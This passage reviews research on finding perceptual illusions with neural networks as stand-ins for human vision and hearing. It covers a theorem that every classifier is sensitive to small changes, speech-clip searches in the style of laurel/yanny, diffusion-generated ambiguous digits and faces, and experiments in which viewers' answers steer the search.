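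Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. The others generally failed to recognize late-stage metamers from an ordinary network, and across all stages, people could usually recognize the metamers that other networks recognized. Many of the errors are therefore specific to one network. This suggests an easy way to screen candidate illusions, by optimizing them on one model and discarding any that don't work on several others. But success on several models doesn't show that people will respond to an image, because networks share some errors.

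### A theorem about small changes

A better surrogate can reduce these errors, but can any classifier avoid being sensitive to small changes? Dai and Gifford proved that none can, including a person who sorts images. They consider all possible images of $n$ by $n$ pixels with $h$ colour values per pixel, where each value has a finite number of levels. A classifier is any rule that gives every image one label. They call a class "interesting" if it contains at least one image but no more than half of all possible images, so at most one class can be too large to qualify. In an interesting class, the share of images that keep their label whenever someone alters up to

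$$2 + n\sqrt{\frac{h}{2}\ln\frac{2}{r}}$$

values is always less than $r$. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels and an $r$ of 1%, this comes to about 633 values. More than 99% of the images in the class would therefore get a different label if someone altered the right 633 of their 150,528 values, or fewer.

Another version of the theorem measures changes by Euclidean length, as Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo did for their budget of 30. With 256 levels per value, a change of length 6.3 is enough for the same 99%.

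A simple classifier shows why most images can lie close to a class border. It sorts black-and-white images of 50,176 pixels by whether more than half of the pixels are white. If each pixel is black or white at random, the number of white ones averages 25,088, with a standard deviation of 112. About 99.7% of all images are therefore within 336 pixels of the halfway point, so flipping at most 337 pixels would change their class. The general proof treats two images as neighbours if they differ in a single value. Repeatedly adding neighbours to any set of images makes the set grow very fast. If too many images in a class were far from its border, adding their neighbours in this way would produce more images than the class contains.

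To apply this to people, Dai and Gifford imagine someone in a room who looks at images on a screen and gives each one a label or leaves it unlabelled. If an image comes up again, a computer repeats the person's earlier answer. If the person leaves everything that looks like static unlabelled, at least half of all images have no label. The labelled images together then form an interesting class, so a small change can remove the label from nearly all of them.

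The theorem implies little about photographs, because it counts every possible image equally and almost all possible images look like static. Photographs are such a tiny share that the 1% of images the theorem doesn't cover could include every photograph ever taken. Even most of the images that a person would label are presumably near-static with a hint of something in it, and we would expect those to lose their label easily. Dai and Gifford mention an earlier theorem by Fawzi and colleagues that concerns natural images, but its bound depends on the generator that defines which images count as natural.

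A small change in this sense also needn't be subtle or misleading. In their demonstration, Dai and Gifford draw the outline of a parachute over a photograph. This alters few pixels, but a viewer who reports a parachute is right. Dai and Gifford suggest that the theorem partly explains why line drawings work so well.

Even if a suitable change exists, an experimenter still has to find it. There are more than $10^{1700}$ ways just to choose which 633 values to alter, and the proof gives no method for picking one. Experimenters can compute a network's gradient, which shows which way to change all the values at once, but they can't compute one for a person. They could try to measure it by changing one value at a time and asking people about each change. Veerabadran and colleagues used about 9,300 answers to detect the effect of whole patterns at their smallest budget. Collecting that many for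 each of the 150,528 values would require 1.4 billion answers for one step of the search, and the effect of a single value would still be far too small to detect.

### Asking people during the search

People can still take part in a search if a model first narrows down what they have to judge. Before his work on the erasers, Chandra did this with sound. In 2018, a recording of the word "laurel" became famous because about half of listeners heard "yanny". Guan and Valiant (2019), in *A Surprising Density of Illusionable Natural Speech*, searched 5,000 words for ones with a similar balance of high and low frequencies and kept the best 50. They tested five clips, and listeners heard each one in clearly different ways.

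Chandra, Kabaghe and Valiant (2021), in *Beyond Laurel/Yanny*, searched more systematically. They took the 10,000 most common English words in each of 16 synthetic voices and considered what happens as a clip slows to 60% of its normal speed. An autoencoder turned each version of a clip $c$ into 512 numbers. If $E(c,r)$ is this list at playback speed $r$, the score is the length of the path it follows as the clip slows down, divided by the straight-line distance between its ends:

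$$S(c) = \frac{\int_{0.6}^{1} \lVert dE(c,r)/dr \rVert\, dr}{\lVert E(c,0.6)-E(c,1)\rVert}$$

A winding path gets a high score because it might go with a sudden change in what people hear. The program drew 200 clips at random, favoring high scores, and 574 people typed the words they heard. From their 14,370 answers, the researchers chose 11 clips that seemed to have two distinct readings. For one clip, 63% of listeners heard "thrilling" at 90% speed and 34% heard "flowing" or "throwing". At 60% speed, the shares were 33% and 58%.

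That is about 1,300 answers for each clip found. The researchers estimate that clips chosen without the score would have yielded about four successes instead of 11, or one for every 3,600 answers or so. The estimate is rough because it rests on the same 11 clips, which they picked by listening, but it suggests how much even a crude surrogate can help. This one uses no information about words, and it only had to be right somewhat more often than chance because people made the final choice.

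Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated ambiguous digits with a diffusion model, using classifiers to steer it at every step. One version pushes a single classifier towards equal probabilities for two digits. The other pushes two classifiers towards different digits, as Golan and colleagues did, while the diffusion model keeps the image looking like handwriting. After one classifier was retrained on people's answers, the correlation between its uncertainty about an image and how much people disagreed about it rose from 0.08 to 0.74.

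They collected 200,000 answers but dropped 154 people who failed attention checks, which left about six answers per image. They count an image as a success if the two intended digits together make up at least 80% of the answers and each makes up at least 10%. With six answers, one person choosing the second digit is enough to meet the 10% minimum, and that person may have pressed the wrong key. The success rate for individual images is therefore less reliable than the size of the experiment suggests, though the retraining could draw on all the answers. A follow-up, *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability on Facial Expressions* (2025), collected 22,450 answers from 66 people on 1,678 generated faces, about 13 per image.

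In these studies, people judged finished images or clips. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) instead lets each viewer's answers steer the generator during the experiment. The program alters a picture, shows the original and the altered version for a fifth of a second each, then repeats one of them and asks which it was. It uses the answers to adjust the size of the next change, to look for the point where the viewer begins to notice. An adversarially trained network supplies three directions of change from each of three stages, and each can be followed forwards or backwards, which gives 18 directions instead of 150,528 separate values. Each new picture has to be ready within two or three seconds.

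Kamao and colleagues were looking for changes that people can't see, but the same procedure could adjust an illusion until it was as strong as possible for one viewer. The network's errors would matter less than in an ordinary search, because the viewer decides how far to go in each direction. Those errors would still limit the search, which could not find an illusion outside the 18 directions.

At five seconds per answer, the first round of the speech search took about 20 hours of people's time, and the digits took about 280 hours. The eraser search took minutes on one graphics card. Because a computer can quickly score thousands of candidates that turn out to be worthless, human answers are best saved for the few that the model ranks highest. The model's errors are also concentrated among those candidates.

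The earlier illustration shows roughly how much those answers help. With the less accurate model, an image that scores 4 has an expected effect of 0.4. If ten such images are tested on people and the one with the largest effect is kept, its expected effect is about 1.9. The best of ten images chosen at random, without any model, would have an expected effect of 1.5. With the more accurate model, the best of ten would reach 3.1.

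These figures rest on the assumption that people's answers measure the effect exactly. Real answers vary by chance, so picking the best of ten also favours images whose ratings were high partly by luck, and those ratings will overstate the effect. Testing the chosen images again with new answers corrects this. Chandra, Kabaghe and Valiant collected about 136 new answers for each of their 11 clips and for each of 18 others.
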